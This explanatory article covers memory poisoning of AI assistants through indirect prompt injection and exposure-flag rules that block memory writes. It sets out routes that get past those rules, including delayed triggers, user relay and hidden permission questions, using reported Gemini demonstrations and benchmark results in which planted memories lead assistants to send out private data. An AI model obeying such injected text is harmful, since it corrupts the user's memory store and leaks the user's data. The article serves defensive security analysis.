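# How injected content reaches an AI assistant's memory despite rules that block writes after exposure to untrusted content

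## How an assistant's memory write is blocked after it reads untrusted content

Persistent memory is text that an AI assistant saves in one conversation and reads again in later ones. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes months later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have this feature, and all three also read material that outsiders can write, such as web pages, emails and shared files, which security researchers call untrusted content. If an outsider gets a sentence from this content into the assistant's memory, that sentence can influence conversations long after the user has forgotten the source.

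Some assistants therefore save nothing to memory after reading untrusted content. How well this rule works depends on how memories are written and how long the rule stays in force.

### Two ways of writing a memory

In an explicit save, the model adds a line to its memory store by calling a memory tool, a function that the developer provides. For example, the model calls this tool when a user asks it to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, says that the original April 2024 feature wrote saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a direct request. Gemini has an equivalent feature. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that users can type an entry into the settings or ask Gemini in a chat to remember something.

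In automatic extraction, a process goes through the conversation, often with a second model, and saves what looks useful without being asked. OpenAI introduced one such process, called "dreaming", in April 2025. It runs in the background, draws on many past chats at once, and has been the basis of a new memory architecture for ChatGPT since June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, in August 2026 Claude stopped summarising conversations after they end and began saving topics while the user chats. The older version rebuilt a summary every 24 hours. Automatic writes can therefore happen during a conversation, when it ends, or overnight, and this timing matters a good deal for any blocking rule that expires.

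Dash, Ge and colleagues at Huawei Canada identify four write channels in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). The first is an explicit instruction to save something. The second is a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, set in the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which the model receives before the conversation). Third, a system may write during compaction, when it condenses a long conversation because the session is ending or the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) is full. Fourth, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. An explicit instruction determines what the system stores. In the other three channels the model decides, so an attacker does not need a command, and a false statement that looks worth keeping may be enough.

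What happens on the way back out is just as important. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, built a simulated email assistant and gave it several kinds of memory in turn:

- The explicit list goes into the system prompt in full at every turn.
- A retrieval store cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters and fetches the eight that best match the user's current message.
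- Mem0, an open-source memory framework, uses a separate model to distil each turn into short facts, and supplies the ten most relevant.
- A sliding window, which served as the baseline, keeps the past text itself and drops the oldest part when space runs out.

In all four cases, the model receives the stored text as part of its context. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from.

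### Indirect prompt injection, and why a saved entry outlasts it

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, contrast it with direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing. In indirect injection, the person typing is the victim, and the attacker may have written a web page the victim asked about. The technique works because a language model processes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, with no structural boundary between what to obey and what only to read. Developers have made models more resistant but have not eliminated the vulnerability. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to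 mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem that is solved once and left behind.

An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window. When the user closes the conversation, the attacker has to get the text in front of the assistant again. A memory write lifts that limit, since one successful save is enough. Brodt and colleagues separate two degrees of persistence. Malicious text in a mailbox or shared document acts only when some later query happens to fetch it. Text in the assistant's own long-term memory, such as Gemini's saved information or ChatGPT's memories, enters every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. (Some memory systems fetch selectively, as Mem0 does, and there the guarantee is weaker.)

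Das and colleagues measured how long a planted entry stays dangerous. Their assistant read one malicious email, then went through 100 harmless sessions before the user brought up a sensitive subject such as tax or health. An attempt succeeded if the assistant then emailed the user's private details to the attacker. With no defence, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) was 80% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the kind of memory, and 15% to 85% for GPT-5-mini. These figures describe a determined attacker, because an automated search refined each attack email against the model and memory type before the test. The user data were synthetic and the inbox was simulated.

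Stored text also has more authority when it is loaded from memory than when the model first read it. An email reaches the model as tool output, which developers train models to treat with some suspicion. Das and colleagues point out that a memory entry arrives in the system prompt, which models trust highly. Filters that inspect tool output don't check the text again at that point.

Deleting the original conversation may not delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who suspects that a document planted a memory has to find and delete the memory itself.

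### The write block as an algorithm

Because a poisoned entry is so hard to contain afterwards, the write block acts before the save. It makes no attempt to decide whether a given web page contains an injection. The system simply records that exposure has taken place, meaning that untrusted content has entered the assistant's context. The record is a single yes-or-no mark, the exposure flag, which security engineers also call taint. Das and colleagues tested a version under the name "no-untrusted-write", and it comes to four steps:

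1. When a session starts, the flag is clear.
2. The developer has listed in advance every tool that can return text written by outsiders. When the assistant calls one of them, the system sets the flag, whatever the text turns out to contain.
3. Before any memory write, the system checks the flag. If it is clear, the write goes ahead. If it is set, the system drops the write.
4. The flag stays set until the session ends.

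In the email assistant, the listed tools were the two that read and search the inbox. The rule is effective because ordinary program code carries out its steps outside the language model. Injected text may well persuade the model to request a save, but the code checks that request without regard to its wording. In the researchers' tests, the block reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less.

Every path that writes to memory needs the check. Das and colleagues blocked writes to the explicit list by making the memory tool return without storing anything. They skipped the extraction step for Mem0, the indexing step for the retrieval store, and the step that adds new text to the history for the sliding window. If an assistant has both a memory tool and automatic extraction, and the developer guards only the tool, extraction can still store injected content.

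A single flag records only that a listed tool ran, not which sentences in the conversation came from outside. The block therefore also stops harmless writes. If a user opens their inbox and then asks the assistant to remember a seat preference, the preference isn't saved, and in the tested version the user isn't told. Outside text that arrives through a source the developer did not list doesn't trigger the block at all. Web searches and inboxes are obvious candidates for the list, but uploaded files are harder to classify because the user supplied them and someone else may have written them.

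A less strict design requires confirmation instead of dropping the write. Confirmation is the user's explicit approval of a particular write before it happens. This allows the seat preference to be saved, but it relies on the user to spot a bad entry.

### How long the flag lasts

Much of the rule's protection depends on how long the flag lasts, which is called its scope. Designers can choose among three scopes, but step 4 does not make this choice explicit.

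Under turn scope, the flag lasts for one turn, meaning one message from the user and everything the assistant does in response. The next message clears it because it is treated as a new instruction from someone the system trusts. Under session scope, which Das and colleagues tested, the flag lasts until the conversation ends. This is because the web page is usually still in the context window three turns later, where the model can act on it.

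Stored-entry scope also attaches the mark to the memory. The system saves each entry with an origin label, which records the channel its content came from and lasts as long as the entry does. When a later session loads the entry, the system flags that session too. Das and colleagues give the rules formally as part of a different defence. Every session τ has a label, sess(τ), which starts as U for untainted. It becomes T, for tainted, when the assistant calls a listed reading tool or retrieves a memory m whose own label, lbl(m), is T. It never returns to U within that session. Any entry the assistant writes takes the session's current label, so lbl(m) = sess(τ).

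A system with stored-entry scope labels the memory entry itself, so it has to allow the write, which the other two kinds of system refuse. Protection then depends on what the system forbids once the labeled entry is retrieved. Das and colleagues forbid a session with label T from emailing anyone. A designer could also forbid the assistant from acting on labeled entries or writing new unlabeled ones.

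This example shows where each scope ends. On Monday, a user asks the assistant to summarise a shared file about an office move, then thanks it in a second turn. On Tuesday, the user opens a new conversation and asks for lunch ideas. Suppose the assistant tries to save one line to memory in each of these three turns, and in the first turn it does so only after reading the file.

| Step | Turn scope | Session scope | Stored-entry scope |
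|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, turn 1: the assistant reads the shared file | Flag set. The system refuses the write. | Flag set. The system refuses the write. | Flag set. The system saves the line and labels it untrusted. |
| Monday, turn 2: the user sends a short reply | Flag clear. The write passes with no label. | Flag set. The system refuses the write. | Flag set. The system saves the line and labels it untrusted. |
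| Tuesday, new session: no entry from Monday is loaded | Flag clear. The write passes. | Flag clear. The write passes. | Flag clear. The write passes with no label. |
| Tuesday, new session: an entry from Monday is loaded | Flag clear. The write passes. | Flag clear. The write passes. | Flag set by the entry's label. The system saves the line and labels it untrusted. |

Turn scope stops blocking writes at the thank-you message. The whole file is still in the context window, but the system now treats the conversation as if the assistant had never opened it. Session scope keeps the block in place until Monday's conversation ends. On Tuesday the system starts a clean session, meaning one in which nothing has set the flag. If the block worked on Monday, there should be no entry from the file to load. If one got in anyway, by a path the flag did not cover, a system with session scope treats it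 as ordinary knowledge about the user. Only the stored-entry column distinguishes the last two rows.

Automatic extraction complicates the table because an overnight process writes when no turn or session is open, so both shorter scopes, applied literally, have expired. To keep the block in force, a designer has to store Monday's flag with Monday's transcript and make the overnight process check it. The results of Das and colleagues cover one kind of automatic extraction, since Mem0 extracts facts after each turn, inside the session. Their experiments do not include a process that works through many finished conversations at once, as ChatGPT's does. If one conversation in fifty contained untrusted content, the cautious choice would be to label the whole resulting summary untrusted, but a user with a busy inbox would then soon have little unlabelled memory left.

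### Which deployed assistants have such a rule

The best public evidence concerns Gemini and comes from outside Google. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a February 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, reports that Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data, and that this restriction appeared to cover the memory tool. Rehberger inferred this from observing the product.

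Google's own descriptions are more general. Gavish lists user confirmation and "tool chaining policies" among the fixed rules that a central policy engine applies in Workspace, Google's office suite. A tool chaining policy governs which tool calls may follow which others, so a rule against writing to memory after reading the inbox would fit the description. Gavish's post does not mention memory, though, so it is unclear whether any of the policies covers it. A rule about tool calls would also miss chat summaries and "personalised insights" that a system can produce without calling the memory tool. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists both among the content that Gemini Apps generate.

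OpenAI took a related step for ChatGPT when it separated connectors, the links to outside accounts, from memory. Its current help page describes no write block. The page lists files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources Memory can draw on, depending on plan and region. It also describes a "Sources" display below some answers, which may show that a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email contributed. The display can help the user trace a strange answer to its cause, but it appears only after ChatGPT has used the memory, and OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor.

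Anthropic's help page describes no write block either. Claude saves topics on its own initiative, and when Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, runs in the cloud, it shares one memory with ordinary chat. Anthropic bars Claude from storing government identity numbers, financial account numbers and criminal history, even on request, and Claude tells the user when it declines. These restrictions depend on the subject of the entry, so they would not stop an attacker from planting a preference for a certain supplier.

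Users can block memory writes themselves by opening a document they don't trust in a ChatGPT temporary chat or a Claude incognito chat, neither of which writes to memory. They have to think of this beforehand, and in ChatGPT, saving a temporary chat ends the protection by turning it into a regular chat, which Memory may then use.

A rule's absence from a help page is weak evidence that the rule does not exist. Vendors have reasons to keep the details of their defences private, and Rehberger learned of Gemini's restriction by encountering it.

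### What the attacker can do, and what the user might do

Whether a write block is good enough depends on the attacker. The attacker here controls only untrusted content, which in the email setting of Das and colleagues means the displayed sender name, subject line and body of an incoming message. The attacker cannot change the assistant's code or system prompt, access the memory store directly, or send messages as the user. Dash and colleagues set the same limits and also exclude memory stores shared by several users.

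Dash and colleagues assume the attacker has only public documentation and does not know which model is running. Das and colleagues assume the attacker may also know the system prompt, the type of memory and the tools, because an attacker can build a copy of a public product and practise on it. The second assumption is safer for judging a defence, since a rule that works only while attackers don't know about it will not work for long.

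An attacker can influence what an honest user tells the assistant. The user may answer a question that the attacker arranged for the assistant to ask, or paste in a stranger's message without reading all of it. Google warns Workspace customers about the second case, in which an attacker shares malicious content and the user unintentionally includes it in a prompt. Both acts put the attacker's influence into the user's messages, the one channel that a write block trusts.

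Under these assumptions, attacker-written content can still reach memory by four routes:

- With a delayed trigger, the injected instruction waits for a later event such as the user's next reply, by which time a flag with turn scope has cleared.
- In a user relay, the user types, pastes or submits the attacker's text as their own message, and the system sets no flag because no listed tool has run.
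- Through paraphrase, the assistant restates the attacker's content in its own words, and the system stores the restatement without any mark of where it came from.
- Through an earlier memory, an entry already in the store brings the attacker's content into a clean session, where new writes are allowed again.

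## Delayed triggers: the write waits for the user's next reply

A delayed trigger exploits the fact that the write block acts only when the model tries to save something. The model doesn't try to save anything while the assistant reads the untrusted content, so the block doesn't act. The model tries to save only after the user's next message, when an exposure flag that lasts only one turn has already cleared.

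Nearly all the public evidence comes from Gemini, which researchers have tested for this weakness since November 2023. Google has changed its defences several times since then, so similar attacks have had different results on different dates.

### How a reply becomes a request to save

The route needs some untrusted content, a conversation of at least two turns and a memory tool:

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise a document that an outsider wrote. The system sets the exposure flag.
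2. The document contains a conditional instruction. It tells the model to save certain text once the user has replied in some ordinary way, and it asks for no tool call before then.
3. The assistant writes its summary and the turn ends. The instruction stays in the conversation, either in the document's text or in the summary, if the injection made the model copy it there.
4. The user replies, thinking that the reply concerns only the document.
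5. Under turn scope, the reply clears the flag.
6. The model processes the whole conversation again, including the instruction, whose condition the reply has now met. It calls the memory tool. The check finds a clear flag and allows the write.

The user's reply in step 4 is a request to save only because the attacker's text gives it that meaning. The assistant is then what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of someone else.

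Suppose the model reads untrusted content in turn *e* and requests a memory write in turn *w* of the same conversation. A turn-scoped block refuses the write only if *w* = *e*, while a session-scoped block refuses it whenever *w* ≥ *e*. An attacker can avoid the turn-scoped block by getting the model to wait until turn *e* + 1. The injected text can still influence the model then because it is still in the context window.

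If the flag lasted only *k* turns beyond the turn of exposure, *e*, the injected instruction would have to delay the write until turn *e* + *k* + 1. The delay has some value, since the user may have closed the conversation by then, but an attacker who can test on the public product will find *k*. If the flag lasts for the whole session, it is set on every turn in which the injected text is present.

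This holds only if the flag lasts as long as the untrusted text does. When the system summarizes a long conversation, the summary can keep the injected instruction, so it has to keep the flag too.

### Gemini's first block and the way round it

Johann Rehberger described the technique in 2024, in Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*. In November 2023 he had tested which tools Gemini (then called Bard) would call while processing injected instructions. It called its extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace extension, which gives access to the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had deliberately blocked sensitive tools once untrusted data entered the conversation, which he had not seen other vendors do.

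He then tested how long the block lasted and found that it covered only the turn in which the email arrived. A user opened a prepared email through Gemini, then made another request. On that second turn, Gemini called the Workspace extension, found a document in the user's files and brought its contents into the chat.

Rehberger considered the damage limited at that point because Google had already closed the known way to send the retrieved data out of the chat. He warned that the impact would be high if Google added an extension that could write something. He had reported the problem in November 2023, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, Google took no further steps against delayed tool use because attackers no longer had a known way to get data out.

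In November 2025 the American research organisation MITRE gave the technique its own entry, AML.T0094, in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, defines the technique as giving an AI system instructions to follow in response to a future event, in order to evade detection or bypass controls. It describes the same gap that Rehberger found, a control that restricts tools only during the turn with untrusted data. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated" and gives the rating "Realized" to others, including one that the hacking group APT28 used in a campaign.

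### The memory demonstration of February 2025

After Google gave Gemini a tool that writes to memory, Rehberger paid for a month's subscription to test it. He reported the result to Google in December 2024, and Embrace The Red published it in February 2025.

In Rehberger's attack, the user uploaded an untrusted document and asked Gemini to summarise it. Apart from the injected instructions, the document was harmless, so the summary looked normal. Because the summary contained the conditional instruction, the text influencing the model by the second turn was Gemini's own output. The summary ended with a question that made a reply likely. When the user answered, Gemini saved several false personal details. They appeared on the page where users review their saved information, and when Rehberger asked Gemini about one of them, it gave the false answer.

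Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved entries when it called the memory tool, so the user had some chance of detecting the write. The notice helps a careful user delete the entry afterwards, but it does not prevent the write.

Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. The rating is partly defensible, because the user has to open the attacker's document and then continue the conversation, and Rehberger himself called the attack a kind of phishing. He replied that the harm to an individual user could still be significant, and that hidden instructions would become harder to spot as models handled longer texts. His working demonstration shows that the route existed, but he published no success rate, so there is little evidence of how reliable it was.

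Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before it stores any memory, and that every sensitive tool require confirmation once untrusted data is in the conversation. The second recommendation amounts to an exposure flag that lasts for the whole session.

### *Invitation Is All You Need*

Within weeks of Rehberger's post, a second group used delayed triggers against many more of Gemini's tools. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They attacked their own accounts, placing the injected text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents.

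Their study matters for the design of a flag because of how Google had divided Gemini. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. Google had put two barriers between the agents. No agent could start another, and each agent's working context was isolated, with only its output passed to the orchestrator.

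A delayed trigger got past both barriers. The calendar agent read the invitation and returned its title, which contained the injected text, and the orchestrator kept that title in the conversation. When the user sent an ordinary reply, the orchestrator itself called the smart-home agent, as it was allowed to do. The researchers used this to turn on a boiler and open the windows of a flat. A memory rule therefore still needs the exposure flag when agents are separated. If only the calendar agent's context carries the flag, the orchestrator can still write to memory.

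Nassi and colleagues included memory poisoning in their risk assessment but did not demonstrate it because, they said, Rehberger had already done so. In June 2026 one of them, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, published a follow-up study, *Gemini's Secret Affair*. Yair wrote that delayed triggers in the earlier research had worked for all the other tools but had never got Gemini to save anything to long-term memory or schedule a recurring action, which the earlier paper had not mentioned. It seemed to him that Google had a stricter check on those features.

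This negative result contrasts with Rehberger's success a few months earlier. Google may have tightened the memory tool after receiving his report. The content also arrived differently, in an uploaded document in Rehberger's test and mostly in the title of a calendar invitation in Yair's. Yair does not say how many attempts his group made, so we can't tell from the two results how well Gemini's memory resisted delayed triggers in early 2025.

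The two sides also judged likelihood very differently. Nassi and colleagues scored each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors and took the average. Most of their attacks, including the memory scenario, received 3 for needing only a laptop, being possible at any time, and taking less than a day to prepare. They received 2 for the skill required, needing the victim's email address, and depending on something users often do. The average was 2.5, which is "very likely" on their scale. They rated the impact of false memories as minor, so the overall risk was medium.

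Google had called the same kind of attack unlikely. The six factors measure how easily someone can mount an attack, not how often it succeeds, so the score overstates the likelihood of the memory scenario, where the group's own attempts had failed. The impact rating, by contrast, may be too low, because it accounts only for a planted memory misinforming the user. Das and colleagues showed in their simulated assistant that a planted memory can also lead it to send out private data.

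### What Google changed in 2025

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In its full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair published on their website, Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had filmed all 14 scenarios. Google wrote that it had introduced explicit confirmation for risky operations involving Workspace data, actions that cross from one application to another, and control of devices. It also said it had improved its handling of suspicious links, deployed a separate classifier model to filter out malicious instructions, and tested these defences by rerunning the original prompts along with numerous variations.

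That list of operations does not include memory. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), which describes the confirmation system in more detail, does not mention memory either. In its example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's calendar events. Gemini lists the events it has found and asks the user to confirm before it deletes them. This kind of confirmation shows the user what the action will affect.

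### A question the user had not noticed

Yair's 2026 study began with another source of untrusted content, the notifications that messaging apps send to a phone. Gemini's voice assistant reads these notifications aloud on request, and anyone who can message the user can put text in them. A voice assistant also suits delayed triggers because it opens the microphone after asking a question and waits for an answer, so the attacker can count on another user turn.

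Simple delayed triggers no longer worked. Yair tried to make Gemini operate a smart-home device after an ordinary reply, and it refused every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. He then varied the conditions to learn what Gemini would accept. It carried out the action if the user asked for it directly, or if Gemini explicitly asked whether to do it and the user agreed.

SafeBreach inferred from this that Google had added a reply check. The check probably compared the user's latest message with Gemini's latest output to decide whether a short answer made sense as permission for the tool. An instruction that waits for a casual reply fails such a check because Gemini had not asked for permission in its previous message.

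The user did not have to notice the question. Yair found ways to hide a request for permission in Gemini's output, so that the user believed their reply answered something else. The conversation history then contained a question and an agreement, which satisfied the check. This way, he got Gemini to save a false name for the user to long-term memory. In a separate test, Gemini scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages.

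The new attack got further than the one Google had blocked. In the earlier research, plain triggers had opened windows and started video calls but had not reached memory. An apparent agreement from the user did reach memory, perhaps because a stricter check on memory would require user consent. Like a memory, the scheduled task persists after the conversation ends, but a write block that guards only the memory tool would not cover it.

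The evidence comes from one researcher's account with video demonstrations, and there is no success rate for the memory write. Google accepted the report Yair submitted on 17 August 2025 and treated it as high priority. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real-world exploitation. SafeBreach relays Google's confirmation but reports no retest of its own.

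### What Google has said about how it checks replies

Google's public accounts of its defences do not describe a check on the user's reply, so the mechanism remains Yair's inference. Three documents discuss related topics.

Gavish explains that Google staff can quickly change the fixed rules in the central policy engine, but classifiers take longer to update because Google has to retrain them on synthetic variants of newly discovered attacks. A reply check could be a fixed rule, a classifier, or part of the model's own training.

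According to a Google help page for administrators, Gemini leaves out emails and documents in which it detects malicious instructions, and users see a security notice when a conversation contains such instructions. This suggests that a filter examines the conversation as well as the files, which would help against an instruction that stays in the conversation until the user's next reply. The page does not specify whether the filter runs again at each turn.

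The most relevant description is in *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a third party's notes on a March 2026 talk by Nicolas Lidzborski of Google. In the design he presented, the orchestrator tracks the session's state, raises its risk estimate as outside data comes in, and restricts later actions according to where the data came from. His example was a ban on fetching outside addresses after the assistant has read Workspace data. He also mentioned attackers who plant dormant triggers that wait for a time or an event.

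Applied to memory, such a record of the session would be a flag with session scope. But the notes do not cover memory writes or the reply check, although Yair had run into the check the summer before. It is also unclear from the notes how much of the design is in use.

### A flag that lasts the whole session

A session-long flag needs the least information of the remedies for this route. The system needs a list of the tools and inputs that can bring in text from outsiders, and a way to detect when the session ends. It does not have to interpret the user's replies. In Rehberger's demonstration, the upload would have set the flag, and the flag would still have been set when the user answered, so the code would have refused the write.

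The longer duration helps only if the developer has listed the source. Both attacks came through sources that are easy to overlook, an uploaded document in Rehberger's case and a phone notification in Yair's.

The longer the flag lasts, the more harmless saves it blocks. People may ask a voice assistant to read their notifications many times a day, and each reading would block such saves for the rest of the conversation. MITRE advises restricting tools once untrusted data enters the model's context, but it allows a compromise. The developer may block automatic calls entirely or require the user's confirmation, and should consider always requiring confirmation for high-consequence actions. MITRE ties the restriction to the context rather than the turn, which is the right choice for delayed triggers.

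### A check that the reply answers a question

A reply check is attractive because it interferes little. If the assistant asks whether to remember a seat preference and the user says yes, the write goes ahead without a dialog box. If Yair is right about how the check works, it also stopped every plain delayed trigger he tried.

To be safe, though, it has to establish which question the reply answers, whether the user perceived that question, and whether the question arose from the user's own request or from text an outsider wrote. The conversation history helps with the first, but it does not record what the user heard or read, and a reply cannot answer a question that never reached the user. Yair therefore advises developers to track every channel through which an assistant communicates with its user, including output the user does not perceive.

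The model's output doesn't show whether it wrote a question for the user or because of an injection. The system could treat every question as suspect once untrusted content has entered the conversation, but that would require a session flag. The reply check is therefore a reasonable way to interpret replies in a clean session. In a flagged session, it uses a possibly compromised conversation as evidence that the same conversation can be trusted.

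### A classifier

A classifier tries to recognise a malicious instruction and remove it before the assistant can act on it, either when the text arrives or while it remains in the conversation. If it succeeds, delaying the write doesn't help the attacker. Google's classifier also doesn't affect ordinary conversations, so users can still save memories after reading harmless documents.

Conditional instructions may be harder to recognise than immediate ones because they request no action when the assistant reads them. Developers can train for that, and Gavish describes how Google expands each known attack into many variants, holds some back for testing and measures results with and without the new defence. These tests show how well a classifier handles variants of attacks Google already knows, but Yair's attack was a new kind. Google was already rolling out classifiers in June 2025, and his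 report arrived that August.

According to notes on his talk, Lidzborski argued that classifiers cannot win against attackers, because rewording or translation may defeat them and one bypass is enough. He also said that because language models are probabilistic, an attack that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Yet the fix that Google confirmed in November 2025 was an improved classifier. That is a sensible repair for a known attack, and quicker than redesigning the product, but when a classifier misses an instruction, it leaves no trace for a later check to use, while an exposure flag still works.

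### A confirmation outside the conversation

The most direct answer to Yair's result is for the system to ask for confirmation in its own interface, separate from the chat, and show the exact text of the proposed entry. Ordinary program code writes the question, and the model supplies only the entry, which the code displays as a quotation. An attacker who controls the conversation can still cause the request to appear but cannot change what the user is asked to approve or pass off a reply about something else as approval.

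For user approval to work, the system needs the final wording of the entry and a reliable way to tie the approval to it. If the assistant shortens or merges the entry after the user has agreed, the approval no longer covers what goes into memory. Automatic extraction makes this harder because it sometimes runs when no user is present, so the system would have to hold those entries until the user's next visit.

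Rehberger suggested having users confirm every memory, which would block this route completely if they read what they approve. Lidzborski doubted that they would keep reading and predicted that they would become "approval bots". Showing the confirmation dialog only in sessions where the flag is set would make it rarer and might keep people's attention. Whether it would is a question for the discussion of the user relay.

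Confirming a memory write is difficult in voice mode. A driver cannot look at a dialog box, and a confirmation spoken by the assistant passes through the same channel that Yair exploited. The system could read out a fixed question and the full entry in a distinct voice, and block the model from adding anything before the user answers. It is safer to hold the entry until the user can see it on a screen, since saving a name or a preference is rarely urgent.

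## User relay: the attacker's text returns as the user's own message

A flag that lasts the whole session stops a delayed trigger because the untrusted text and the memory write occur in the same conversation. In a user relay, the user brings the attacker's text into a new conversation, where the flag is not set. The system receives what looks like an ordinary request from the account holder to remember something, so the rule does not block the write.

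### How the text leaves the system and comes back

Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to summarise a supplier's newsletter. Reading it sets the flag, which blocks every memory write until the conversation ends. The summary mentions a new address for invoices. On Wednesday the user opens a new conversation and asks the assistant to remember that address, and the write passes. If an attacker wrote the newsletter, the attacker's address is now in memory.

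The flag worked on Monday, but it records only that the assistant read outside text, not that the user read it too. Between the two conversations, the address existed only in the user's head, on the clipboard or in a notes app, and no software carries the flag through any of those. Keeping the flag active for longer wouldn't help unless it applied to the whole account permanently. An origin label on stored entries wouldn't help either, because the system stored nothing on Monday to label.

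The assistant may never have read the attacker's text. People pick up claims from web pages in an ordinary browser, from letters and from phone calls, and then repeat them to their assistant, so there is no exposure event to record.

In a relay, the user's message contains the attacker's content itself, whereas in a delayed trigger the user's reply only sets off a waiting instruction. A plain false statement is enough for a relay because the model doesn't have to obey anything, so making the model more resistant to injected instructions has no effect on this attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions and places direct user instructions outside its scope, as part of the context in which an injection is judged. That boundary is sensible for the paper's purpose, but a defence could cover every category in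 the taxonomy and still leave this route open.

The drawback for the attacker is that this route depends on the user, who must either find the text worth bringing back to the assistant or submit it without reading it.

### What the system can observe in each form

Relays differ in how much evidence they leave for the software that receives the message.

| Form | What the software can record | What it can't tell |
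|---|---|---|
| A link or button that fills in the prompt | The whole text arrived with the link, before the user touched the keyboard | Whether the user read it before sending |
| Pasted text | That a paste happened, and which characters it inserted | Who wrote them |
| A forwarded or uploaded file | That a file arrived, and its contents | Who wrote the contents, and how much of them the user has read |
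| Text the user retypes or restates | Keystrokes | That the idea came from outside |

In the first three forms, a designer can treat the event as exposure and set the flag. Blocking saves from pre-filled prompts would inconvenience few people, because hardly anyone needs a link that writes to their assistant's memory. But people often paste their own drafts from other programs, so a system that flags every paste will block saves of text the user wrote. A finer rule marks only the pasted text as untrusted, but the software then has to keep it separate from the typed text all the way to the memory store.

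Forwarded files and messages can arrive under the forwarder's name instead of the original sender's. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a company's assistant trusts email from inside the organisation and distrusts email from outside. If an employee forwards an outsider's message to a colleague, a system that checks only the last sender would treat it as internal.

When the user retypes the attacker's text, the message contains nothing to flag. The Wednesday request in the example above looks the same whether the address came from an attacker or from the supplier.

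### Buttons that write the prompt for the user

Of these forms, only the pre-filled prompt has public evidence of widespread use. Microsoft (2026) described the practice in February under the name "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company puts a button on its website that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The button links to the assistant and fills its input field with a prompt, as though the user had typed it. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Some of these links came by email.

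Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and the researchers found no criminals. They traced the trend to freely available tools, including website plugins, that build such buttons. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into memory.

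These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many clicks led to a saved memory, so the success rate in ordinary use is unknown. The mechanism worked at least in a demonstration, in which a popular assistant saved a fictional website to its memory as a trusted source. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The sample may also exclude much of the activity, because people can click a button on a web page without the link ever passing through email.

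Besides promoting one company, a false preference of this kind may lead an assistant to give extra weight to whatever strangers post on a site it has stored as authoritative. Microsoft points out that many of the sites also host comments and forums.

Microsoft lists separating user instructions from external content among its protections. Whether this helps against pre-filled prompts depends on how the system classifies the link's text. The text arrives in the place reserved for the user's own words, so a system that classifies text by its position will treat it as the user's. The application can identify the text's source because it extracted the text from the link. It could treat the submitted prompt as exposure to untrusted content, refuse memory writes for that conversation, and still produce the summary the user wanted. Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, read prompts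 before using them, and periodically review the assistant's saved memories. For companies, it supplies search queries that find links to assistants containing memory-related words. These queries help with investigation after the fact but miss links that use words not on the list.

Microsoft lists pasted prompts as a separate route, in which someone tricks the user into copying a prompt that contains memory commands. It gives no counts for this route.

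### Whether people notice

A relay would often fail if people recognised attacker-written content when they saw it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of recognition with 303 participants recruited online. Each participant worked with an AI agent on three of nine simulated tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to email, in a session of about 40 minutes. The researchers had already compromised the agent, in some tasks through hidden instructions in a document and in others through its memory or tools. Afterwards they asked neutrally whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

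The participants also saw one of three kinds of warning:

- With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed the deception.
- With a small reminder beside every answer, 20.0% noticed.
- With an alert that interrupted the work and required acknowledgement, 25.0% noticed.

Only 2.7% could describe the attack correctly. Under the disclaimer, people with technical or coding expertise did slightly worse than the others, at 6.8% against 9.6%. In the medical task, which participants rated the most serious, 7.3% noticed the attack.

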